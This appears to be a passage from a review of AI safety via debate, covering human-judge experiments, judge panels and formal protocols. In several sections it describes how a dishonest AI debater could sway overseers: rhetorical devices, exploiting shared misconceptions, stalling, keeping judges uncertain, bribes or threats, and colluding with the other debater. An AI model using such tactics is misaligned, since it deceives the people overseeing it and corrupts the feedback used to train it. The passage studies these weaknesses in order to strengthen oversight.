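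By the same arithmetic, consultancy in the COVID-19 study would have been about 72% accurate, slightly better than debate's 70%, if the consultant had been wrong in only 25% of cases and judges had responded to it as before. The two would have been equally accurate if the consultant had been wrong in about 30% of cases. These estimates are rough, because judges who knew that the consultant was usually right would probably have trusted it more, and a model's own mistakes may be more convincing than wrong answers assigned to it.

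However, as Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues objected, accuracy can be the wrong measure. If the verdicts are meant to train the AI, the relevant measure is how much more often the judge accepts a right answer than a wrong one. In the COVID-19 study, judges accepted 84% of the consultant's right answers and 63% of its wrong ones, a difference of 21 points. In debate, the side defending the right answer won 70% of the time and the other side 30%, a difference of 40 points. Debate would therefore give the AI a stronger incentive to give right answers, even at error rates where consultancy produces more accurate verdicts.

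The hypothetical protocol also looks better by this measure. With it, judges accept 77% of right answers, down from 82%, and 47% of wrong answers, down from 62%. The gap between these rates grows from 20 to 30 points, whatever the AI's error rate. Kenton and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off with AI judges.

These calculations assume that the judge does not know which answer the AI would give if asked directly. A judge who knows, or thinks they can guess, may favour that side before either debater argues. Recchia and colleagues call this an implicit consultancy effect. For example, people judging whether a model is truthful when it says it shares its developers' values could already be inclined to believe it because of its good record on other tasks. Recchia and colleagues recommend testing protocols on judges who have first seen the AI's answer and its reasons for it.

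## Rhetorical manipulation in detective-story debates

Judges can err because they hold a false belief or trust an AI system too much, but a debater can also cause errors through the style of an argument. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University measured this effect in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They took debates between two language models, rewrote one side in a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, and counted how many more people sided with it. They preregistered the study by recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.

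### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The debates are about four short detective stories from the website 5-Minute Mystery, each with a known culprit. One debater accuses the culprit, and the other accuses an innocent suspect whom many of the website's readers suspected. In *The Diamond Necklace*, a host leaves her necklace on her bed during a dinner party and later finds it gone. The culprit, Fiona Duncan, wears pointed heels, which leave marks in the thick carpet. The innocent suspect, Colonel Barrow, arrives in a baggy suit with large pockets, but the host has hung up his coat, so he could not have hidden the necklace in it.

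Judges read only the debate, which had six turns and was roughly 600 to 800 words long. In the first two turns, each debater retold the events, choosing facts that suited its side but accusing nobody. Each then made its accusation, and in the last two turns each attacked the other's case. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but could not invent new ones.

For each story, the researchers produced one plain debate and 16 manipulated versions, applying each of four devices to each side in two variants. This gave 68 debates in total. The opening turns were the same in every version of a story, and only the manipulated side's accusation and rebuttal changed.

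Anchoring usually means that a first number or impression pulls later judgments towards it. In this study, the manipulated debater began its accusation with one incriminating point and returned to it in the rebuttal, presenting it as the point that all other evidence had to overcome. For the second device, overlooked fallacies, the debater used one of seven kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim or pretending that only two explanations were possible. For jargon, it described ordinary facts in legal or technical language. In the researchers' example, a witness's slip about timing becomes a "localized temporal inconsistency". For verbosity, it lengthened its case by adding a second reason and the facts behind it.

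The judges were 400 people recruited through Prolific, who received $4.50 for about 15 minutes and another $0.50 if they chose correctly. After a practice round with feedback, each judged one debate. The researchers excluded two people who could not say what had happened in the story and 29 who had read faster than 400 words a minute, although the preregistered plan did not include a limit on reading speed. Of the remaining 369, 297 had read a manipulated debate and 72 a plain one.

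### How far the verdicts moved

Liu and colleagues analysed the verdicts with a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a choice. Side A is whichever side spoke first. The predictor X is +1 if side A used a device, −1 if side B did, and 0 in a plain debate. The model is then

log-odds of choosing side A = α + βX.

A positive β means that devices help whichever side uses them. Because the predictor is signed, one coefficient covers both sides, which assumes that a device helps A and B equally in log-odds. The estimates were α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, so the model predicts that 69.3% of judges choose side A when A uses a device and 52.0% when B does. The average shift towards the side using a device is half that difference, or 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002).

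The log-odds effect is less than a third of the 1.2 assumed for a rhetorical device in the earlier hypothetical example. If only the liar used a device this strong, an honest debater's win rate would fall from 70% to about 62%, or from 90% to about 86%. A device therefore changes more verdicts when the judge is close to undecided.

Judges in this study identified the culprit correctly in 51% of the plain debates and 52% of the manipulated ones, which is no better than chance. The devices did not lower accuracy overall because the researchers gave them to the true and false sides equally often. If there were as many debates with a device on the true side as on the false side, as planned, the published totals imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a device and 43% when the false side did.

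The raw percentages fit the model less well than the headline result suggests. Judges chose side A in 70.8% of plain debates, 66.9% of those where A used a device and 49.7% of those where B did. Compared with the plain debates, devices helped B, the second speaker, a great deal but did not help A, the first. With only 72 people in the plain group, this imbalance may be due to chance. The 8.6 points come almost entirely from comparing the two manipulated groups, so the evidence that devices matter is stronger than the evidence that they help both speakers equally.

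All four devices appeared to help, but none had a statistically significant effect alone.

| Device | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | .105 |
| Overlooked fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | .201 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | .201 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | .052 |

When the researchers corrected for running four tests, all of these p-values rose above .2. Only 72 to 76 people judged each device, so a real 8.6-point shift in verdicts would produce a significant result only about one time in three. The study therefore cannot rank the devices or show that any one of them is harmless.

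### The advantage of speaking first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the devices. Judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second (p < .001). In the plain debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. Across all the debates, judges chose the first speaker 61% of the time.

However, the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the first pair of stories may simply have been easier. The researchers write that their balanced design removes confounding from the order effect, but the design does not separate the effect of order from the effect of story.

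The table below gives other figures from the study that help to check this explanation. The share of readers' votes is the culprit's share of the guilty votes that the website's readers cast for the two suspects. The models are six language models the researchers used to screen the debates, and the last column covers the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | True side spoke | Readers' votes for the culprit | Models right on the plain debate | People right |
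|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 84% | 3 of 6 | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 53% | 2 of 6 | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 58% | 3 of 6 | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 86% | 5 of 6 | 51% |

People who read the full stories found the two pairs about equally hard. Human judges did worse on the pair in which the true side spoke second, while the models did better on it. This makes it more likely that the human judges favoured the first speaker, though the debates about some stories may have presented the evidence in a way that misled people but not models. With only four stories, a few unlucky choices could still produce most of the difference. Researchers could settle the question by running each debate in both orders.

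This flaw does not affect the 8.6-point result, because both sides of every story used every device. But the same shortage of stories makes that result less certain than its interval suggests. The model has no term for the story, so the interval reflects variation among judges but not how much the effect might change with other mysteries.

### What the judges noticed

After the verdict, judges rated how noticeable any biased argument had been. The instructions defined bias as style or reasoning that might sway a judge, not merely taking a side. Some bias was reported by 55% of judges who had read a manipulated debate and 49% of those who had read a plain one. Of the 297 judges of manipulated debates, only 88 (30%) could say which side the manipulation was on, and 33 (11%) could name the rhetorical device.

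Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = .014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognising a rhetorical device may lead people to discount the argument. But judges were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, so they may instead have been more willing to call a side biased because they had already rejected it. Those who identified the manipulated side were about as accurate about the culprit as the others (52% against 51%).

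Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Judges who were familiar with a particular device sided with the debater using it just as often as those who were not. Judges who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who did not (42% versus 58%), though this was one of many comparisons and only just significant (p = .048).

Judges who mainly cited physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for everyone else (86 of 186). This was the most promising sign, but it is a correlation, and most of it comes from one story. In *The Diamond Necklace*, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the rest. In *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, judges who cited physical evidence were right less often than the others (63% compared with 76%). Only three judges cited it in the remaining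 two stories combined.

The physical evidence in *The Diamond Necklace* was mainly the heel marks, the strongest point against the real thief, so citing it was nearly the same as explaining why one had chosen the right answer. The 85% therefore does not show that telling judges to look for physical evidence would have improved their verdicts. Relying on physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices either. Those who did so sided with the manipulated debater 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all the judges whose explanations the researchers analysed.

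### How the design affects the estimate

The debater facing the manipulation had no chance to point out a fallacy or translate the jargon into plain English. Its turns were the same as in the plain debate, and the researchers had instructed both models to respond to a fixed summary of the opposing case and ignore its wording. The estimate is therefore probably too high for a real debate, where the opponent is supposed to expose such tricks. The study also tested how style affects judges more directly than it tested whether debate protects against style.

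Screening the debates also pushes the estimate up. Six language models judged each version, and the researchers generated a new one unless at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed the other way. In the versions they kept, the models changed 97 of 384 verdicts, a shift of 25 points, compared with 8.6 for people. People and models may respond to style differently, but the screening alone would produce some of that gap, because it kept chance changes towards the manipulated side and rejected chance changes away from it. Without screening, the same instructions would probably have produced weaker manipulations. However, a debater trained against a judge would go through a similar selection, so the screening is less artificial for training than for ordinary use.

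Verbosity is the least convincing example of manipulation among the four devices because it added evidence as well as words. A judge may reasonably find two reasons for suspecting someone more persuasive than one. After reading a debate in which the colonel's accuser used verbosity, one participant sided against the colonel because of his baggy suit and its large pockets. The researchers had prepared two reasons for accusing him, and the pockets were the second, so the extra content seems to have persuaded this judge, not the length. Counting verbosity as manipulation raises the overall estimate only a little, as the other three devices average 7.8 points.

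The judges were also paid little, read one short debate and could not ask questions. Practised judges might be harder to sway, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect in a serious oversight programme.

On the other hand, the researchers told each debater which single device to use, and debaters could not invent facts, adapt to the judge or learn from earlier verdicts. Trained debaters could combine several devices and drop any that failed, which would make the effect larger than 8.6 points, and training that rewards persuasion would encourage this. The study cannot show how often trained models would use these particular devices. The 8.6-point figure is probably too high for one unscreened device that an opponent can answer, but it is not an upper limit on what a debater trained to persuade could achieve.

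### Balanced speaking order

If judges favour the first speaker, developers can stop this from systematically rewarding one side by holding each debate in both orders, with different judges, and averaging the verdicts. With the accuracy figures from this study, the honest side would win 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, an average of 52%. Balancing the order therefore removes the unfair advantage but doesn't make judges better at finding the truth, and it doubles the number of verdicts needed for each question. It also doesn't address the rhetorical devices, which either speaker can use.

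Evidence suggests that the problem affects AI systems as well as human judges. In *When Order Matters* (2026), AI agents discussed a question in turn and settled on a majority answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones rather than after them, it had more influence and the group's answers were more accurate. The agents both debated and voted, so the result is weak evidence of how large the effect would be for a person who only reads the debate.

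Alternatively, both debaters can write at the same time, as Michael and colleagues had them do for opening speeches. Neither debater can then respond to the other's opening, but the judge still has to read one opening first.

### Checklists and explicit criteria

Liu and colleagues also suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They take the idea partly from courts and state that such measures have made decisions more consistent across judges. But the article they cite, *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007), presents checklists mainly as a proposal. It argues that trial judges tend to decide by intuition and that a list of factors would prompt them to stop and deliberate.

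Guthrie and colleagues' supporting figures come from medicine, where a computer system that reminded doctors of possible diagnoses reduced unsafe diagnostic work from 45.2% of cases to 32.7%. A debate judge's task is different, because the judge already has both answers and needs help weighing them. Guthrie and colleagues also warn that lists can contain overlapping factors, encourage mechanical decisions, or have little effect because judges look at only a few items.

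Research on jurors gives more direct but mixed evidence. *Diverging Decisions?* (2025) reports two experiments in which mock jurors decided a defamation case. Some gave a single overall verdict, while others answered a series of factual questions on a special verdict form. Jurors who gave an overall verdict were more likely to side with the person suing, both in the first experiment, with 267 people, and in the second, where 292 people deliberated in groups and the special form also required reasons. Explicit questions can therefore change verdicts, but a change in how often one party wins does not show that the verdicts are more accurate.

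*Diverging Decisions?* reviews earlier work that gives two reasons why criteria might fail. Jurors who begin to favour one side tend to reinterpret new evidence to fit, even after a warning, so they may use a checklist at the end only to justify a decision they have already made. Breaking a case into separate items can also do harm. In one experiment, mock jurors' decisions fit the evidence less well when they received it item by item than as a story.

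Before any person saw the debates in the detective-story study, a language model scored both sides on clarity, organisation, evidence, argumentation, responsiveness and conduct. A debate passed only if each side scored at least 27 out of 30. Every debate with deliberate fallacies met this standard, though the researchers had to regenerate some of them first. A language model using a general scoring guide can therefore give high marks to bad reasoning. Criteria for human judges would probably have to name specific faults and require judges to look for them.

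*Can we trust the judge?* proposes a more detailed procedure, in which a third AI agent flags claims that seem likely to exploit human biases and the judge rates the truth of each claim before choosing a winner. Rating claims first might make judges less likely to fit the evidence to a verdict they already prefer. But the flags could also mislead judges. In the detective study, about half the readers of plain debates already thought they saw bias, so an agent that flags too much could turn them against a sound argument.

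None of these results shows that a checklist would reduce the 8.6-point shift. A direct test would be fairly easy because Liu and colleagues have published all 68 debates. Researchers could give a checklist to half of a new group of judges, then compare the two halves on the shift towards the manipulated side and the share of correct verdicts. They would need both measures because a checklist that made judges suspicious of every argument could reduce the shift without helping them find the culprit.

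## Panels of judges instead of one

Developers can ask several people and combine their verdicts instead of improving each judge. Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues tested single judges and panels in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which the machine learning conference NeurIPS accepted for 2026. Their 507 human judges were native English speakers recruited through Prolific.

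The debates covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each judge first chose between two opposing general statements, such as whether or not humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of judges who chose correctly and incorrectly roughly equal, if necessary by randomly dropping people from the larger group.

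The judge then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. On supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one was that the country had paid for early research and lost interest when the idea proved unworkable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three speeches of up to 100 words. One pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. After reading the debate, the judge answered again.

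The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no experts checked them. At least one is open to dispute. They counted as true the general statement that 3D bioprinting has made it possible to fabricate human organs artificially, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ.

### One judge at a time

Ninety-two people each judged one debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 people judged consultancies with the same model, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

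The debate judges' initial accuracy was below 50%, so answering at random would have raised it to 50%. Their final accuracy was not significantly better than guessing (p about 0.18). But their changes favored the correct answer, as they corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers and abandoned only four of their 38 right ones. If they had switched just as often regardless of which answer was right, accuracy would have risen by about four percentage points instead of 16.

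Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before joining a discussion. Including them gives a better estimate of the final accuracy. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, and the final figure is clearly better than chance (p about 0.002).

The evidence that debate worked better than consultancy is weaker. Carro and colleagues tested the change in accuracy within each condition, but a significant change in one and not the other does not show that the two conditions differ. Compared directly, final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24 (p about 0.25). The changes in accuracy differ more clearly (p about 0.03, uncorrected), but that comparison favours debate because its judges were less accurate at the start and had more mistakes to correct.

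| | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Average confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 → 68 |
| Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) | 57 → 73 |

People did correct their judgments through debate, as the study's title indicates, but they corrected at least as large a share of their mistakes after a consultancy. Unlike consultancy judges, though, debate judges rarely gave up a right answer (p about 0.001 for the difference). In their COVID-19 experiment, Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern in people with stronger prior beliefs. In Carro and colleagues' consultancies, judges were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose by 16 points, compared with 10 after a debate.

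Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as those who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that corrections carry over to related questions. But the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to 13 points, and 58.4% was not significantly above chance in a group of this size.

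### Three votes on the same debate

To study voting, the researchers sorted 216 people who had already given verdicts into 72 panels of three, so that all the members of a panel had read a debate on the same question. The members never communicated. A majority vote counts each verdict equally, while a confidence-weighted vote adds up the confidence ratings on each side, so one judge with a rating of 90 outvotes two with ratings of 40 and 45.

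| | Number of verdicts | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote | 72 panels | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 72 panels | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI judges | 105 people | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

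Both kinds of vote improved by 19.4 points (p = .028 for each), the largest gain in the study. Much of this gain comes from majority voting itself, which moves accuracy further from 50%. It lowers the accuracy of a group that starts below chance before the debate and raises the accuracy of a group that ends above chance afterwards. The people in these panels improved by 13 points individually. When accuracy is close to 50%, a majority vote of three independent judges multiplies a small change by about 1.5, which would turn a 13-point gain into 19.5 points.

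For a developer choosing between a panel and a single judge, the final accuracy matters more than the gain. Panels voting by majority were 62.5% accurate, compared with 58.6% for the 324 individuals. With only 72 panels, the 95% interval for the panels' accuracy is about 51% to 74%, so the experiment cannot show that voting was better than using one judge.

The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weaker still. After the debate, 47 panels reached the right answer with weighted voting and 45 with majority voting. Before the debate, the figures were 33 and 31. Weighting gave the same small advantage at both stages, so it did not change how much the debate helped.

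### When a majority is more accurate than one judge

If three judges are each right with probability p and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. The majority is right about 62% of the time if p = 0.58, but only 38% of the time if p = 0.42. This is the smallest case of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which adding independent judges makes the majority more accurate if each judge is right more than half the time and less accurate if each is right less than half the time.

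If three judges are each 58% accurate and always give the same verdict, the panel is also only 58% accurate, because the second and third votes add no information. Real panels fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time on seven questions out of ten, but a common misconception lowers their accuracy to 30% on the other three. Their errors on any one question are otherwise independent.

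| Size of panel | Ordinary questions | Questions with a common misconception | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 judge | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| 3 judges | 78% | 22% | 61% |
| 25 judges | 98% | 2% | 69% |

As the panel grows, its overall accuracy rises, but its verdicts on questions involving the misconceptions end up almost always wrong. Those questions matter most if training pushes debaters towards arguments that exploit the misconceptions. In that case, a developer who looked only at overall accuracy, in the last column, would wrongly conclude that a larger panel was safer.

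The human panels showed a similar split. The majority vote was correct after 83% of debates when most members had started with the right general belief, and after 42% when most had started with the wrong one. For individual judges, the figures were 70% and 44%. Voting therefore widened the gap between the groups, and nearly all of its benefit went to panels where most members had started with the right belief.

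The overall figure of 62.5% also depends on the researchers' decision to use 36 panels of each kind. If 80% of the public held the wrong general belief, only about one in ten random panels would have a majority that held the right one. At this study's accuracy rates, panels would then be right about 46% of the time and single judges about 49%. If 80% held the right belief, the figures would be about 79% for panels and 65% for single judges. A developer who doesn't know which belief is right can't tell which case applies.

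In training, developers also have less need for a majority vote, because random errors average out over many debates. They could instead use each side's share of the votes as its reward, which reflects that a 2–1 verdict is less certain than a 3–0 one. Kenton and colleagues did this with eight votes from the same AI judge. Repeated votes from one model reduce its random variation but not its habitual mistakes. A panel can reduce those as well only if its members tend to make different mistakes.

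### Discussion among judges

Some of the human judges discussed the debate in an online chat after giving their own verdicts. Each group had two to four judges and a neutral coordinator, who encouraged everyone to take part and closed the chat after three to ten minutes. Discussion barely changed the judges' accuracy (63.0% before, 62.2% after) but raised their average confidence from 66 to 71.

In another condition, each person discussed the debate with two language models, one assigned to each statement. The researchers did not tell participants they were talking to AI systems. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change, and confidence rose from 71 to 76. Mixed panels are appealing partly because people and models may make different mistakes, but two models with assigned positions add more debate rather than two independent opinions.

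Carro and colleagues also ran panels made up entirely of language models, with each judge given a right or wrong general belief in its instructions. In three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, and those in the majority 8% of the time. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mix of models with different demographic profiles, but it did not help when all seven were the same model (50.9% before, 48.1% after). Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the profiles, it is unclear from this experiment which of the two helped.

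The researchers also report that forcing a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, they counted the 4.1% of panels that failed to agree as wrong, which could account for most of the drop. The tendency to conform does not depend on this scoring rule, and other work also suggests that discussion can make AI judges worse. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, studied four biases, including a preference for longer answers and a tendency to follow the majority, and found that debate among AI judges amplified them.

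However, using different models does not guarantee different mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviewed 20 combinations of models and format, and in 14 of them, at least 70% of the judges' errors were accepting a wrong solution. The judges with this tendency included Gemini, Claude and Qwen models. A mixed panel of such judges could still help, because they may wrongly accept different solutions, but it would help less than if some of them leaned towards rejecting.

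### Keeping only confident verdicts

Developers could discard verdicts that judges are unsure about instead of collecting more verdicts on each question. Carro and colleagues tried this on verdicts from the single judges and the human discussion groups. Without a filter, 61.3% were correct. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 raised this to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only slightly, to 75.0%, and left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

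At the higher threshold, a developer would have to collect about 360 verdicts to keep 100, and 25 of those 100 would still be wrong. The discarded verdicts were right about 56% of the time, so confidence did help predict accuracy. But this kind of filter removes the questions that judges find hardest, which are the ones where developers most need supervision.

If confidence is informative, it could also improve the weighted vote. For independent judges of known accuracy, the best weight for each vote is the log-odds that the judge is right. A judge who is right 75% of the time gets a weight of 1.10, and one who is right 56% of the time gets 0.24. Under this weighting, one very confident judge should outvote two less confident ones, but adding up the raw ratings often gives the opposite result, since two ratings of 60 outweigh a single 90.

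Both methods depend on confident judges being more accurate, which varies by task. A 75% confidence threshold left far fewer mistakes in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where judges could rely on verified quotations. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, confident judges were no more accurate than others. The odds of siding with the manipulated debater also rose by about 19% for each point on the seven-point confidence scale (p = .048). Filtering those verdicts by confidence would have slightly increased the share favoring the manipulated debater without improving accuracy.

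A false belief can even reverse the relationship between confidence and accuracy. Language model judges that were given a wrong general belief were less confident in their correct answers than in their mistakes, so filtering out low-confidence verdicts would have tended to remove a larger share of the correct ones than of the wrong ones. Human judges with wrong general beliefs did not show such a clear reversal, but the beliefs in this study were about unfamiliar subjects. Among mistaken judges in the COVID-19 experiment, the most confident were the least likely to change their minds after a debate.

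If only confident verdicts count during training, debaters are also rewarded for making the judge feel certain, and a debater who cannot win honestly has a reason to keep the judge unsure so that the verdict is thrown out.

### Could a diverse jury stop a dishonest debater?

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata make a theoretical case for panels in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026). A recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, narrows the dispute to one small claim. In Carro and colleagues' summary of the argument, systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury may reduce this danger. The jury needs to perform well even on the worst claim a debater can lead it to, and its average accuracy may be a poor guide to whether it will.

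Suppose a liar can steer the debate to any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is wrong about ten of them. The judge is 99% accurate on average, but a liar who knows which ten can win every time. Now suppose three judges decide by majority vote, and each is wrong about ten claims, independently of the others. The expected number of claims that at least two judges get wrong is only about 0.3, so the liar will usually have no claim that can win a majority.

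This protection weakens as the liar has more claims to choose from. With 100,000 claims and the same error rate, about 30 would fool at least two of the three judges. Five judges would reduce the expected number of claims that fool a majority to about one. But if all the judges are wrong about the same claims, the liar still wins every time, however many judges there are. Voudouris, Witte and Akata likewise predict that when judges share a bias, majority voting preserves the error and extra judges do not help.

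The experiment supports this prediction. Voting did not correct the errors of human panels in which most members had started with the wrong general belief. Panels of seven identical AI judges did no better than panels of three. The experiment tested beliefs that the researchers had measured or supplied in advance, whereas a developer might not know about the biases that a trained debater would find.

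The claim that diversity makes a jury harder to exploit remains largely untested. Carro and colleagues did not compare panels of diverse people with panels of similar people. They found that diverse AI panels improved through discussion, but they did not test voting. The benefit of independent errors is clearest in voting, since discussion lets one judge's mistake spread to the others.

The debaters also had no opportunity to exploit the judges, because they defended fixed statements, did not know what the judges believed and were not trained on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore describe average performance, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata are concerned with the worst case. A jury that does well on questions chosen by researchers could still fail on a claim that a trained debater would choose.

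Since the data are public, researchers could first check whether people who read the same debate made the same mistake more often than they would if their errors were independent. For a direct test, they would have to train some debaters against a single judge and others against a jury, then measure how often each group wins with a false claim. They would also need a jury of new members at the end, because debaters might learn the weaknesses of the people who trained them.

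## Formal models and protocols that allow for wrong verdicts

Experiments measure how often particular judges err against particular debaters, but a guarantee that also covers untried strategies requires a mathematical model. The 2018 proof assumed a judge who makes no errors. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, modeled a judge who reasons well but can take in only a limited amount of evidence. They found that this limit alone can let a wrong answer win.

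### When telling the truth wins

In Kovařík and Carey's main model, the world is a list of features, and the question asks for a quantity that depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each states an answer, then they take turns revealing N features each. The judge starts with correct probabilities, updates them on each revealed feature, and ends with an estimate of the quantity. The debater whose answer is closer to this estimate wins. Debaters do not lie about features, because the judge can check a feature and punish a lie. But the judge treats the revealed features as if the debaters had not selected them to persuade.

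If the quantity depends on at most N features, the correct answer wins, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. If it depends on even one more, the winning answer can have the largest error the scale allows.

Some questions are unfair because one side needs far more arguments than the other. Suppose a machine is safe only if all 20 of its parts work, the judge gives each part an even chance of working, and each debater can reveal ten features. Even if every part works, the honest debater can show only ten working parts. If the opponent reveals nothing about the other ten, the judge gives the machine a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe, and the opponent wins.

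Other questions keep the judge uncertain or repeatedly change the judge's mind. If the answer depends on whether the number of faulty parts is odd or even, and each part has a 50% chance of being faulty, the judge's confidence in either answer stays at 50% until the debaters have revealed the last part. If faults are rare, each revealed fault makes the judge switch confidently to the other side. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that seems to settle the question. The honest debater then has to spend one or more turns revealing equally unlikely facts that cancel it.

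Developers can look for such failures by reversing the speaking order. In this model, the last speaker has the advantage. If the judge would end at 0.3 with one order and 0.7 with the other, the winning answer can be wrong by at least 0.2, half the gap. Kovařík and Carey note that anchoring could favour the first speaker in practice, as may have happened in the detective-story debates.

Debate works better when each argument is independent evidence, as with the pros and cons of a car. The log-odds of the arguments then add up, so each debater does best by using their strongest arguments, and the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

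Kovařík and Carey suggest modelling a biased judge as one who starts with the wrong probabilities, but they leave the analysis to later work. As a simple example, suppose the pieces of evidence are independent and a judge who should give the correct answer a starting probability of 50% gives it 10%, which lowers its log-odds by 2.2. If the two sides' best arguments together raise the log-odds by 3.0, an unbiased judge ends at 95% and the biased one at 69%, so both pick the correct answer. If the arguments raise the log-odds by only 2.0, the biased judge ends at 45% and picks the wrong answer. Strong evidence can therefore overcome a fixed bias, but it helps less if the judge also undervalues every argument for one side.

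Kovařík and Carey also list failures that their model leaves out. A debater might find a "bug" in the judge. It might also use bribes or threats, which work if the judge believes them, even if the debater could never follow through. Two debaters might collude if their rewards are not strictly opposed. A losing debater might complicate the debate on purpose to make the result more random.

### The human oracle

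Later theory narrows the human's role to that of an oracle, a black box that takes a small question and returns an answer. A procedure, M, could settle a hard question by working out every possible argument and counterargument and asking a person about the small claim at the end of each line. If every claim splits into ten and there are six levels, M needs a million human answers. That is too many to collect, so the debaters follow a single line of argument and a person answers one question at the end.

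*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines what a debate protocol has to achieve. If the claim is true, an honest defender must win with at least a set probability, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, an honest opponent must keep the defender's chance of winning below a second, lower probability. The honest side must do this with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge should need few human answers, ideally the same number however large the problem is.

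These guarantees concern whether debate gives the same result as M. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out, such analyses take the human answers as correct by definition. If people answer some questions wrongly, M may reach a false conclusion, and a perfect debate will reach it too.

M can overcome random error by asking several people the same question. Suppose it needs correct answers to 100 questions, and each person is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. With one person per question, M would almost never get all 100 right. With a majority vote of 25 people on each question, it would get all 100 right about 96% of the time. But as with panels of judges, voting does not correct a misconception that most people share. M can avoid such a systematic error only by reaching its conclusion through different questions.

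### Letting the challenger overwrite human answers

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a debate rule for systematic errors in unknown places. He assumed that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution, without assuming that anyone knows which ones. The debate then works as follows:

1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to refute it.
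2. Bob chooses which questions to flag. They may make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution.
3. When the debate reaches a question that Bob has not flagged, a person's answer counts as usual.
4. When it reaches a flagged question, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that survives every set of errors of this size.

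Suppose there are 100 equally likely questions and ε is 3%, so Bob can overwrite three answers. Alice claims a bridge is safe, and people have to say whether it passed various tests.

| Alice's argument | People's answers | Answers Bob must change | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe if it passed all five tests | 5 passes | 1 | Bob |
| Safe if it passed most of seven tests | 6 passes, 1 failure | 3 | Bob |
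| Safe if it passed most of seven tests | 7 passes | 4 | Alice |

The rule works because Bob can always flag the questions that people get wrong. Suppose the bridge is unsafe because it passed only three of the seven tests, but people believe that it passed six. Bob replaces the three wrong answers with the right ones and wins. Alice could win with this false claim only if people were wrong about all four failed tests, which would break the assumption that they make at most three errors.

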